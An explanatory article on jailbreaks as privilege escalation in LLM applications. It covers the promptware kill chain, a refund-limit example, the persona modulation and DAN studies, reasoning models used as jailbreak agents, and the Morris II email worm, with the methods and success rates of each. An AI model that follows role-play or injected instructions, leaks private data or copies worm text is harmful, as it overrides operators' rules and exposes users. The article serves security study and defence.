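# Jailbreaks as privilege escalation in multi-stage attacks on LLM applications

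## Why a jailbreak is described as privilege escalation

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model (LLM) do something it was trained to refuse or that the instructions of the product it runs in forbid. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) traces the word to ordinary software, where hackers reverse engineer a system and exploit its flaws to gain privileges. The first jailbreaks of chatbots produced forbidden text, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. Companies have since connected the same models to mailboxes, calendars, code repositories and payment systems, and in many attacks on these products the jailbreak is an early step towards stealing data, spreading messages that copy themselves or making unauthorised payments.

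In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody gave you. For example, an intruder might enter a network with an ordinary user's account and then find a way to act as its administrator. Several researchers now classify jailbreaks as privilege escalation, while others object that a jailbreak gains no permission at all. The disagreement is about which of an application's limits a jailbreak can remove.

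### The parts of an LLM application, and its limits

An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around a language model. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary code around the model puts together its input each time a user writes something. The input starts with the system prompt, in which the developer has written instructions about what the assistant is for, what tone to take, and what to decline. The user's message comes next. Many applications also do retrieval, which means the code searches a store of documents or emails and copies the relevant ones into the input.

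The builder may also give the model tools, which are functions that do things such as send an email or query a database. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request with the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding code carries it out. An agent is an application that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls.

The system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved documents reach the model as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The builder instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the code adds a candidate's CV, in which the candidate has hidden a line ordering the system to approve him. A programmer can keep commands and data apart in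 a database because the engine handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, so the hidden line may work as an instruction.

Three kinds of limit determine what an LLM application will do for a stranger. The model's developers train it to refuse certain requests, and this training carries over to every product that uses the model. The application's builder adds rules in the system prompt. Both of these limits act through the model by making some outputs more likely and others less likely, so they hold only to the extent that the model follows them. The third kind is permissions enforced in ordinary code. For example, a database account may allow reading but not writing, and a payment function may check the amount before it pays. Text in the model's input can't change what that code accepts.

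A jailbreak, in the usual case, is just more text in the input. It changes what the model writes, so it can undo a trained refusal or override a rule in the system prompt. Against a permission in code, the most it can do is make the model send a request that the code turns down. (The code may have bugs of its own, of course, and a careless builder can give the model a tool that edits the permissions.)

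### A refund limit in two places

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. The shop wants to cap refunds at 50 dollars, but the developer states this limit only in the system prompt. A customer asks for a full refund on a 400-dollar order, and the assistant declines and mentions the limit. The customer then asks the assistant to play a character who is exempt from the shop's limits, and this time the model writes a refund request for 400 dollars. The payment code checks only that the order exists, so it pays the full amount.

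The refund tool in that story could pay 400 dollars from the day the builder installed it, and one sentence of English kept customers from using it that way. The attack got past that sentence without breaking into the payment system.

If the payment code also enforces the limit, the same jailbreak still works on the model, but the code rejects the resulting request. The code only prevents what it checks for, so the attacker can still get 50 dollars that the shop does not owe him. If it checks each payment separately, he can get the whole 400 dollars through eight refunds of 50, so the code has to add up the refunds on each order. It also has to take the customer's identity from the login and not from the model, because a jailbroken model may name any customer the attacker likes.

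OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* uses nearly the same case. It compares an AI agent to a support worker who can give out gift cards and refunds, and who hears all day from people who may be trying to mislead him. The worker wants to act for the employer, but the employer cannot rely on that alone. OpenAI concludes that the agent, human or AI, must have limited capabilities.

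*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested how well limits in the prompt work by giving models an explicit list of which tools they were and were not allowed to call. Three models still had unauthorised invocation rates between 48.5 and 68.5 per cent, and the strongest prompting method left up to 37 per cent of adversarial attempts unblocked. The paper's remedy is a proxy, a program between the model and its tools that hides the tools the agent may not use and checks every call again when the agent makes it. The percentages may well change with other models or better prompts (the experiments left out worked examples and step-by-step reasoning), but the proxy's checks work the same way whatever the model, provided that the credentials are honest and nobody has tampered with the tool list. Some of the failures that the proxy guards against happen because models follow instructions badly, without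 any attacker involved.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and the seven stages

Prompt injection means getting attacker-written instructions into the model's input. It is direct when the attacker types them as the user, and indirect when the attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the application later reads. People often use the term interchangeably with jailbreaking, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as complete once the attacker's text is in the model's input, and jailbreaking as whatever then keeps the model from refusing to follow that text.

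The shop's assistant shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to forward a customer's order history to some address. The assistant routinely forwards order histories, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome and the injection is enough. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that injection may suffice when the model would perform the action anyway. A 400-dollar refund is different because a rule restricts it.

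Usage is less consistent outside Brodt and colleagues' paper. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. A customer who types a jailbreak into his own chat window therefore commits a prompt injection according to Brodt and colleagues but not according to OpenAI. Liu and colleagues differ from both, defining a jailbreak as a process that uses prompt injection to get around safety features.

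Brodt and colleagues needed the distinction because they place the two steps at the start of a longer sequence. A kill chain, in security, is a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can interrupt it at any of them. Theirs covers what they call promptware, prompts that behave like malware once an application's model processes them. It has seven stages:

1. **Initial access** (prompt injection): the attacker's instructions enter the model's input.
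2. **Privilege escalation** (jailbreaking): they get past the model's trained refusals or the system prompt's rules.
3. **Reconnaissance**: the injected prompt makes the model probe its surroundings for files, tools and other agents.
4. **Persistence**: the instructions survive beyond one exchange, in stored documents or in the application's memory.
5. **Command and control**: the application keeps fetching fresh instructions that the attacker posts on the internet.
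6. **Lateral movement**: the attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users.
7. **Actions on objective**: the attacker gets what he came for, such as data, money or the power to run code.

Unlike the intruder in older kill chains, who studies the target before breaking in, promptware does its reconnaissance from inside, using the model's own access to the context. Command and control needs persistence, because an attacker cannot keep steering an application if the injected instructions are lost after one exchange, but no other stage needs command and control. Persistence is stronger when the instructions are in long-term memory, where they enter every later conversation, than when they are in a stored email, which must happen to be retrieved by a query.

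Attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once, and the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. The paper describes the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and none of the 36 incidents and studies it sorts into these stages went through all seven.

### Willingness as a privilege

Brodt and colleagues concede that an LLM has no user accounts and no root access (root is the administrator account with full control on many systems). They use "privilege" to mean the model's "willingness to exercise capabilities it possesses" but does not normally use, either because of its training or because the system prompt forbids it. A jailbreak escalates privilege by getting the model to use those capabilities.

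"Willingness" is a loose word for how likely the model is to comply with a given request, but the definition is clear enough to apply. In the first version of the shop, a successful role-play makes the assistant more willing to refund 400 dollars, so it counts as an escalation. It also counts in the second version, where the payment code then blocks the refund. The authors account for this odd result by also holding that the application's permissions limit the severity of whatever follows.

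In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for the online magazine Lawfare, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) compare a jailbreak to an attacker's move from a standard user account to an administrator account. The comparison fits the model well but fits the application poorly. An administrator account gives the intruder access to files that the operating system had blocked, whereas a jailbreak gives no access to anything that the application's code had blocked. The essay more carefully describes a jailbreak as unlocking the full capability of the underlying model, which is much less than full access to the application.

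### The narrower meaning, and MITRE's two headings

Liu and colleagues had already used "privilege escalation" in a much narrower sense, for one type of jailbreak prompt. They took 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website in the spring of 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns in three types. *Pretending* changes the setting of the conversation, for example to a game or an experiment, but keeps the forbidden question. *Attention shifting* changes the task too, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. *Privilege escalation* tries to switch the restrictions off outright. Its prompts claim a special developer or administrator mode, invoke a superior model, or have the model simulate a jailbreak.

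A prompt can belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Of the 78 prompts, 76 (97.44 per cent) use pretending, 14 (17.96 per cent) use privilege escalation and 5 (6.41 per cent) use attention shifting. Only one of the two prompts without pretending uses privilege escalation, by claiming a developer mode. The other 13 privilege-escalation prompts all combine their claim with some kind of fiction.

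That overlap makes the success rates hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues put 40 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, five times with each prompt. Simulated jailbreaks succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts and superior-model prompts in 93.3 per cent, against 87.4 per cent for character role-play. The researchers suggest that the first two types do better because they aim at the highest level of access and because mixing in pretending makes them more complex. Since 13 of the 14 prompts are mixed, these two effects cannot be separated in the data. Every attempt also succeeded on two of the eight topics, which OpenAI turned out not to restrict. Without those topics, the rates drop to about 91 per cent for each of the first two types and 83 per cent for role-play. The original rate for simulated jailbreaks is also based on only 400 attempts, compared with 14,000 for role-play.

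*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) still uses the narrow sense. It sorts jailbreaks into seven families, based on the literature and on 1,364 conversations in which students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked an Italian model. Its "privilege escalation" family covers claims of an administrator mode, assertions that the model is already free of its limits, and even capital letters, which imitate the look of a command. Role-play belongs to a separate family, impersonation. A persona-based jailbreak, which asks the model to act as a character without its usual limits, is therefore privilege escalation in the kill chain but impersonation in this taxonomy. Even within the narrow sense, the line between privilege escalation and role-play is hard to draw. Liu and colleagues count the superior model as privilege escalation, while Giarrusso and colleagues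 mention a "superior" AI persona as a subdivision of role-play.

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps widely used catalogues of attack methods, puts jailbreaks in two categories. Its catalogue for AI systems, *ATLAS* (2020, still updated), distinguishes tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) from techniques (how). The entry for jailbreaks, *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054), lists the technique under Defense Evasion when the attacker wants the model to reveal information or write harmful content, and under Privilege Escalation when the attacker wants it to invoke tools or perform actions. On this reading, the same role-play prompt can belong to either category depending on the attacker's purpose, and both versions of the refund attack count as Privilege Escalation.

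Neither Privilege Escalation nor Defense Evasion describes a jailbreak exactly. MITRE defines Privilege Escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, such as those of an administrator account, but a jailbreak changes no account. Its definition of Defense Evasion is about avoiding detection by security software, and a customer who persuades an assistant to break its rules isn't really doing that. MITRE's jailbreak entry is also broader than the kill chain's second stage because it includes changes to a model's weights (the numbers set by training). Someone with a copy of an open model can remove its refusals this way without injecting a prompt.

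### Was the refusal ever an access control?

Sceptics reply that a learned refusal never controlled access to anything, so bypassing it is not privilege escalation. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) argues that "LLM safety training is not a security boundary", because a model may refuse to write an attack on request yet process the same attack when it arrives inside a document. Refusals also vary between models. A small Llama model refused roughly 95 per cent of requests to write attacks in three families, while a much larger one wrote 95 per cent of those in one family and refused 97 per cent in another, which concerned the theft of secrets. These figures do not measure how often a model obeys an attack that it reads, but they do show that refusal depends heavily on the model and the subject, which would be unacceptable in an access control.

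David C reaches a similar conclusion about prompt injection. Current models, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but he doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. He advises builders to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and says an LLM may be the wrong choice if the remaining risk is intolerable. He is writing about instructions and data rather than trained refusals, but the advice applies to both.

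Official advice has moved in the same direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American agencies co-wrote, recommends that organisations consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the main measures in that advice as sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, organisations should not rely solely on built-in safeguards.

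*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take their plans from an LLM, turns the objection into a rule that the model may propose an action, but only an authenticated person or system may set the authority under which the robot acts. The rule applies even if the operator hosts the model locally, fine-tunes it and gives it a protective system prompt. For example, the robot may learn about a corridor from a sign on the wall, but the sign cannot change the destination in the signed mission.

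The objection is right about engineering, since a builder who takes the description of refusals as a "privilege boundary" literally may leave the refund limit in the system prompt. It is weaker as a reason to drop the term altogether, because Brodt and colleagues say openly that they mean willingness and do not ask anyone to rely on it. They rate training against jailbreaks as a probabilistic defence and want further defences at every later stage.

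David C proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that a less privileged party manipulates into making a request on its behalf. The shop's assistant, for example, is allowed to call the refund tool and the customer is not, so a customer who jailbreaks the assistant is in effect calling the tool himself. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the tools. MITRE also notes, in a separate entry on the abuse of an agent's tools, that agents may have tools their users cannot reach directly. The jailbreak doesn't change the assistant's permissions in the payment system, but it lets the customer do something he could not do before, which is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense.

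Refusal could also be turned into a real access control. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) describes a method that gives users and information explicit permission labels and trains the model to work out, as part of its reasoning, whether a user may have an answer or take an action. This is more precise than training the model to refuse harmful requests in general. But the check still happens inside the model, which is what a jailbreak manipulates, so the sceptics' complaint applies here too.

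David C prefers a rule that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. A jailbreak can let a user do things that the assistant is allowed to do and the user is not, and the rule removes that difference in privileges. Under the rule, a support assistant could read the customer's own orders and submit a refund claim for the shop to decide, which the customer could already do on the website.

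## The persona modulation study of role-play jailbreaks (2023)

The customer in the refund example got past the shop's limit with a role-play request. Such requests were common from the start, and nearly all the prompts that Liu and colleagues collected in early 2023 involved some form of pretending. Later that year, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) studied "persona modulation", their name for steering a model into a particular personality, in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They had one language model invent the characters and write the prompts, then measured how often three models produced harmful text in response.

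### Why playing a character can weaken a refusal

Developers train a chatbot in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it written in the voice of a particular person or character. A model that can continue a pirate's speech or a swindler's letter has in effect learned to play those characters. During post-training, the developers teach it to play mainly one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, and to refuse harmful requests.

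A model can still play other characters after post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as bringing out and refining one of the many characters that the model has learned to simulate. In Anthropic's plain-language version of this account, the user is talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on three open models that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

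The conversation also affects which character the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvisational theatre, who has no fixed part at the start. Many characters fit the first lines of a conversation, and each further line makes some of them less likely. A prompt that describes a lawless character at length therefore makes the model less likely to reply as the careful assistant.

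In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attribute the same weakness to conflicts between training goals, which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can bring them into conflict. Playing a character is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has started writing in the character's voice, a sudden refusal would also be an unlikely continuation, given the text it was trained on.

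Wei and colleagues tested part of this explanation on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 7 when the prompt told it to start its answer with an eager opening, but with only 2 when the prompt told it to start with a plain greeting. The numbers are small, and the researchers could not inspect how OpenAI had trained the model, so they call their evidence for the explanation indirect.

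They also propose a second cause, mismatched generalisation. Safety training is much narrower than pre-training, so a request in an unusual form may lie outside what the model has learned to refuse. Their main example is a request in a computer encoding that the model can read but that its safety training probably didn't include. Elaborate fiction may sometimes work for the same reason. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on both explanations, and tests the second by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

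### "Do Anything Now" and the prompts people shared

In the best-known early role-play jailbreak, users told ChatGPT to become DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character free of OpenAI's rules. The earliest copy that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected for *Do Anything Now* appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and the chat platform Discord about a month later. Some versions gave the character points and deducted some for each refusal.

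Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from labels that users had given them. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one, so this was largely the work of amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The researchers also grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, most of which had fewer than nine prompts.

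Many of the jailbreaks closely resembled harmless prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. This makes role-play jailbreaks hard to filter by meaning, because a filter strict enough to stop them would probably also block a lot of harmless fiction.

The team then tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, with 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 68.5 per cent, and the best prompt reached 99.8 per cent. These rates include topics such as political lobbying, on which models often answered without any jailbreak. On some of those topics the jailbreaks lowered the success rate, because a badly designed prompt could itself cause a refusal.

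After OpenAI responded, about 71 per cent of the tested prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023. The most effective prompts still succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time, and the protection depended heavily on wording. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in these prompts, the success rate rose to 85.7 per cent.

In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues saw a similar limit on targeted training. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 24 of their 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. (They write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their table shows a 9 per cent success rate for a developer-mode prompt.) Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, but Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside these prompts. For each of the 32 requests,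 at least one of the other attacks in the study worked on Claude.

### How Shah and colleagues automated the personas

The prompts in these tests had been public for weeks or months, so developers could train against them. Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could produce new ones cheaply for any harmful topic, and whether prompts written with one model's help would also work on other models.

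Shah and colleagues break the attack into four steps. The attacker picks a category of harm, then a specific question within it, then a persona that would willingly answer, and finally writes a prompt that gets the target model to adopt the persona. For disinformation campaigns, for example, the persona was an aggressive propagandist. The last step takes the most work, because models generally decline to adopt such a persona when told to directly. The researchers estimate that a successful attack by hand takes between one and four hours.

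In the automated version, a single handwritten prompt set up GPT-4 as an assistant that did the remaining work. The paper withholds that prompt and the ones GPT-4 produced. GPT-3.5 generally failed in the assistant's role, so the automation depended on a capable model.

The researchers drew up 43 categories of content that the providers' usage policies prohibited, from academic cheating to terrorism. For each category, GPT-4 generated one question, five personas and three prompts per persona. They sent each prompt to the target model three times, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. For comparison, they also asked each model every question 20 times without a persona. Generating the 45 answers for a category cost less than three dollars and took under ten minutes.

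The study targeted GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. Without a persona, the harmful-response rate was 0.23 per cent on both GPT-4 and Vicuna, and 1.40 per cent on Claude 2. The table gives the rates with a persona, overall and for six of the categories.

| Share of answers scored harmful, with a persona | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 categories | 42.5% | 61.0% | 35.9% |
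| Promoting xenophobia | 97.8% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Promoting sexism | 82.2% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Disinformation campaigns | 77.8% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Encouraging illegal hacking | 13.3% | 48.9% | 6.7% |
| Encouraging identity theft | 4.4% | 33.3% | 15.6% |
| Spreading malware | 13.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the overall figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its abstract and tables agree with the numbers here.)

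The prompts thus worked on models that had not been used to write them, and they worked best on Claude 2. This was surprising at the time because an earlier attack, which used machine-optimised text developed on Vicuna, had succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time on GPT-4 but only 2.1 per cent on Claude 2. Shah and colleagues infer that the earlier attack had transferred badly to Claude 2, and that the model had not been especially robust.

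Claude's results across the two studies also suggest that training against known role-play prompts did little to stop new ones. The comparison is rough because Shah and colleagues tested Claude 2, a later model than Claude v1.3, and used different questions and scoring.

The researchers also tried a semi-automated version, in which a person corrected the assistant's drafts and continued the conversation with the target. This took 10 to 30 minutes and produced harmful answers to almost all the questions, including some on which the automatic attack had done poorly. However, they reported only selected examples and gave no success rate to compare with the others.

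### What the 2023 figures measure

GPT-4 also scored the answers. It was given each answer and the name of the category, but not the question, and classified the answer, yes or no, as containing any harmful content of that kind. To check the scoring, the researchers labelled 300 answers themselves. They agreed with 91 per cent of GPT-4's harmful labels, but GPT-4 flagged only 66 per cent of the answers they considered harmful, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. If the same error rates applied to GPT-4's own answers, the true figure would be about 59 per cent, not 42.5.

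The measured rates are a lower bound on text that a reader would call harmful, but not on danger, because many of the questions were very mild. GPT-4's own safeguards kept it from writing explicit ones. The question for promoting sexism asked about the roles of men and women in society, and the one for advocating genocide asked for thoughts on population control. A model given a persona answered such questions as a bigot or a fanatic, but a model with no persona could answer them harmlessly, so the low rates in the comparison don't show that it was refusing.

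The category for exploiting personal data, for example, scored an average of 72 per cent across the three models, but its question was only about ways information can be used. The Claude 2 answer that the paper reproduces is an ugly speech, in a villain's voice, about blackmail and toppling governments, and it would not help anyone steal data.

This may be why the rates are so high for xenophobia and sexism and so low for malware, where the model has to supply something usable, not just answer in character. However, the study used only one question per category, so the differences could also come from the choice of questions.

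Shah and colleagues also report that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 185 times as often with personas as without them. The percentages are a better guide than this ratio, because the rate without personas, 0.23 per cent, works out at only 2 answers out of 860. Two more harmful answers without personas would have halved the ratio.

A more important limit for attacks on LLM applications is that, for GPT-4 and Vicuna, the researchers put the persona in the system prompt, which a customer of the shop could not edit. Claude 2 did not support system prompts, so they supplied the persona as ordinary user input, as a customer would. Claude 2's 61.0 per cent is therefore the figure closest to an attack from outside, although even there the persona had no builder's rules to override.

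Shah and colleagues argue that a persona is more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer, because the model stays in character and can help with a task of several steps. This would matter a great deal in a multi-stage attack, but the automated experiment did not test the claim. It scored only the first reply, and none of the models had tools to misuse.

The rates were measured on three models from 2023, and their makers have since released much safer and much more capable ones. The prompts and the idea of having one model attack another have remained useful for longer. Lu and colleagues reused the prompts in 2026 to test a defence.

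### Reasoning models that jailbreak other models

In a more recent study in *Nature Communications*, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) report a more alarming overall jailbreak success rate of 97.14 per cent. Reasoning models are language models that developers have optimised to work through a problem in steps before answering. The researchers instructed four of them (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) to persuade nine other models to give harmful help, then let them proceed without further intervention.

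In each ten-turn conversation, the attacking model tried to get the target to fulfil one of 70 harmful requests, from areas such as cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. It could plan its next message in a space hidden from the target. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every answer from 0 to 5, although the last two were also among the nine targets. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, and it required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. This is a much stricter standard than counting any harmful content as a jailbreak.

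The attackers' main method was flattery or rapport-building, used in about 85 per cent of cases, rather than role-play. They also claimed an educational or research purpose in 69 per cent of cases and posed a hypothetical situation in 66 per cent. The hypothetical situations most closely resemble the persona prompts, but the study gives no separate success rate for them.

The attack depended on the conversations. When the researchers put the 70 requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant model averaged under 0.6 on the six-point scale. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, and only 4 of 900 answers got the top score. Their conclusion that reasoning ability is essential to the attack seems a little strong, since they tested only one non-reasoning model and one of the four reasoning models also did badly.

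The 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring answer at least once. Every request had four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, or 360 chances, and a single success was enough. It is therefore not the probability that a given attack on a given model will work. For that, the separate results are more informative:

- **By target:** Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to 2.86 per cent of the requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 32.86 per cent, GPT-4o to 61.43 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 to 90 per cent.
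- **By attacker:** Qwen3 235B succeeded on 12.86 per cent of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43 per cent, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 on 90 per cent.

Even these numbers overstate the attack's success, because each target faced all four attackers and each attacker could try all nine targets. In cybercrime, the area with the most top scores, only 7.89 per cent of individual answers reached a 5, though many of the answers scored came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful. Qwen3 did poorly partly because it often explained its strategy to the target, and it sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak.

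The 42.5 per cent from 2023 and the 97.14 per cent from 2026 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that models have become much easier to jailbreak. Shah and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from at least one model in 42 of their 43 categories. If they had counted as Hagendorff and colleagues did, their headline figure would have been about 98 per cent.

The attackers were also only partly autonomous. Their instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive pretesting, suggested persuasion strategies and explained how to deal with refusals. Attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The three models that judged the answers agreed only moderately on exact scores, although their average was very close to the researchers' own ratings on a sample of 100 answers. Nobody could check whether all the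 harmful instructions in the answers were accurate.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested one countermeasure, attaching a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received. They tried it on ten of the requests, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. Only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the average highest score per conversation fell from about 4.0 to 2.6. They did not measure how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless requests.

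## The Morris II email worm (2024)

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next, often without anyone clicking on anything. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) turned an email into a worm, which they named Morris II after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The email contains a role-play jailbreak and spreads when AI email assistants copy it into the messages they write. The model's text is sent as somebody's email, with private information attached, whereas Shah and colleagues scored only a model's answers to questions.

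In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested text and image worms on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. They used some of their own emails in the tests. They revised the paper in January 2025 with larger experiments, mostly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the figures below come from that revision.

### The test assistant

The researchers wrote their own email assistant with LangChain, a software library for building LLM applications. It could write a new email from a subject line, expand the user's draft, or write a reply. Before each of these tasks, the code searched the user's stored mail for the most similar emails and added them to the model's input. It compared emails using an embedding algorithm, which turns a text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning.

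The assistant could therefore read the user's mailbox, a few emails at a time, and write text. It could not choose who received that text, because the application fixed the recipient. The builder told the model to use the retrieved emails as context but gave it no rules about private information or about instructions inside an email, so a jailbreak had only the model's training to overcome.

The mail came from the Enron dataset, a public collection of real emails from a bankrupt American energy company. The researchers picked 20 employees at random and gave each a mailbox of 50 received and 50 sent emails.

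### From one mailbox to the next

Suppose an attacker sends the worm to Ben, who later writes to Carol. Both use the assistant.

The message first has to get into Ben's stored mail. This takes no jailbreak, since anyone can email him and the application stores incoming mail automatically.

The message then does nothing until Ben asks for a draft on a subject close enough for the search to find it. The attacker can improve his chances by starting the email with harmless text on a likely subject. The jailbreak plays no part in retrieval either, because the search ranks emails by similarity, regardless of sender.

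Once the model reads the message, the role-play tells it to act as an email assistant with a different name and two extra duties: copying the whole message into the draft and listing private information from the other emails. This persona is much milder than DAN and doesn't claim to be free from any rules. Cohen and colleagues still call the role-play "privilege escalation" because its purpose is to make the model follow the rest of the message. They consider it the only difficult part to write, but it is easy to find because people share jailbreaks online.

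The Morris II researchers report no trial of the same message without the role-play, so their paper doesn't show how much the jailbreak contributed. Brodt and colleagues class the message as a role-play jailbreak, but injection alone may have been enough, because a model not instructed otherwise might well have copied a paragraph on request.

Copying depends on the model's obedience in the same way, but sending does not. In this version of the attack, Ben sends the draft to Carol himself, and her application stores it, so her mailbox now contains the worm. The draft ends with a block of strange instructions and a list of private details, which Ben will probably delete if he reads it through. The researchers reply that users should not have to make up for a system's vulnerabilities, and that a fully automatic assistant has no user to check its drafts. They call the worm "zero-click", but *Compositional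 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this only means the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. The application still has to store, retrieve and process the message.

The stolen details go to Carol, and the attacker cannot redirect them to himself because no text in the model's input can change the recipient. He can still embarrass Ben or spread spam and phishing links. He does nothing after sending the first email, so the attack has no command and control. It also has no reconnaissance.

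The image worm in the first version of the paper needed less from the user. It attacked an application whose builder had let the model's output determine what happened to an incoming email, such as whether it was forwarded. An attacker who controlled that output could therefore make the application forward an infected email as soon as it arrived, without waiting for a search to find it.

### How often the worm spread

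To measure the text worm, the researchers added it to each employee's mailbox and had the assistant write 3,000 emails, 1,000 for each of its three tasks. They multiplied three rates: how often the search found the worm, how often the draft contained an exact copy of its instructions, and how often the draft leaked at least one private item. When the model received 20 emails as context, the result was about 20 per cent for replies and expanded drafts, or one new infection for every five emails. It was lower for new emails because their subject lines did not mention Enron, so the search found the worm less often. These rates are a little conservative because they count only exact copies, and a slightly altered copy may also work.

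How often the search found the worm depended on the message's opening text and the embedding algorithm. When the search returned 70 per cent of a mailbox, it found the worm 77.1 per cent of the time if the message opened with a paragraph about Enron from Wikipedia, and 19.5 per cent of the time if it opened with congratulations. When the search returned 60 per cent of the mailbox, the rate was 57.1 per cent with Google's embedding algorithm and 19.9 per cent with a small open one.

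These retrieval rates largely reflect how much of the mailbox each search returned. A search that returns 70 per cent of a mailbox finds the average email 70 per cent of the time, so even the best opening did only slightly better than an ordinary email. The headline rate of one in five is also close to the average, because the search returned 20 emails, about a fifth of each test mailbox. In a mailbox of 10,000, a search for 20 emails would find the average one 0.2 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows what the victim writes about could beat the average, perhaps by a lot, but the experiment did not use mailboxes of a realistic size.

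A separate test followed the worm through chains of 20 employees. The researchers placed it among the model's context emails at every step, so the test measured only whether it survived repeated copying. Up to the 11th step, more than 90 per cent of drafts contained both the exact instructions and some private data. By the 20th step, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 per cent, depending on how many emails the model read at once. The researchers attributed the decline to randomness in the model's output.

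The rate also depended on the model. With ten context emails, it stayed near 100 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropped to 64 per cent by the 20th step on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the worm failed mostly through copying errors, it will spread further through models that copy more accurately. These figures give no evidence that the models of the time were refusing.

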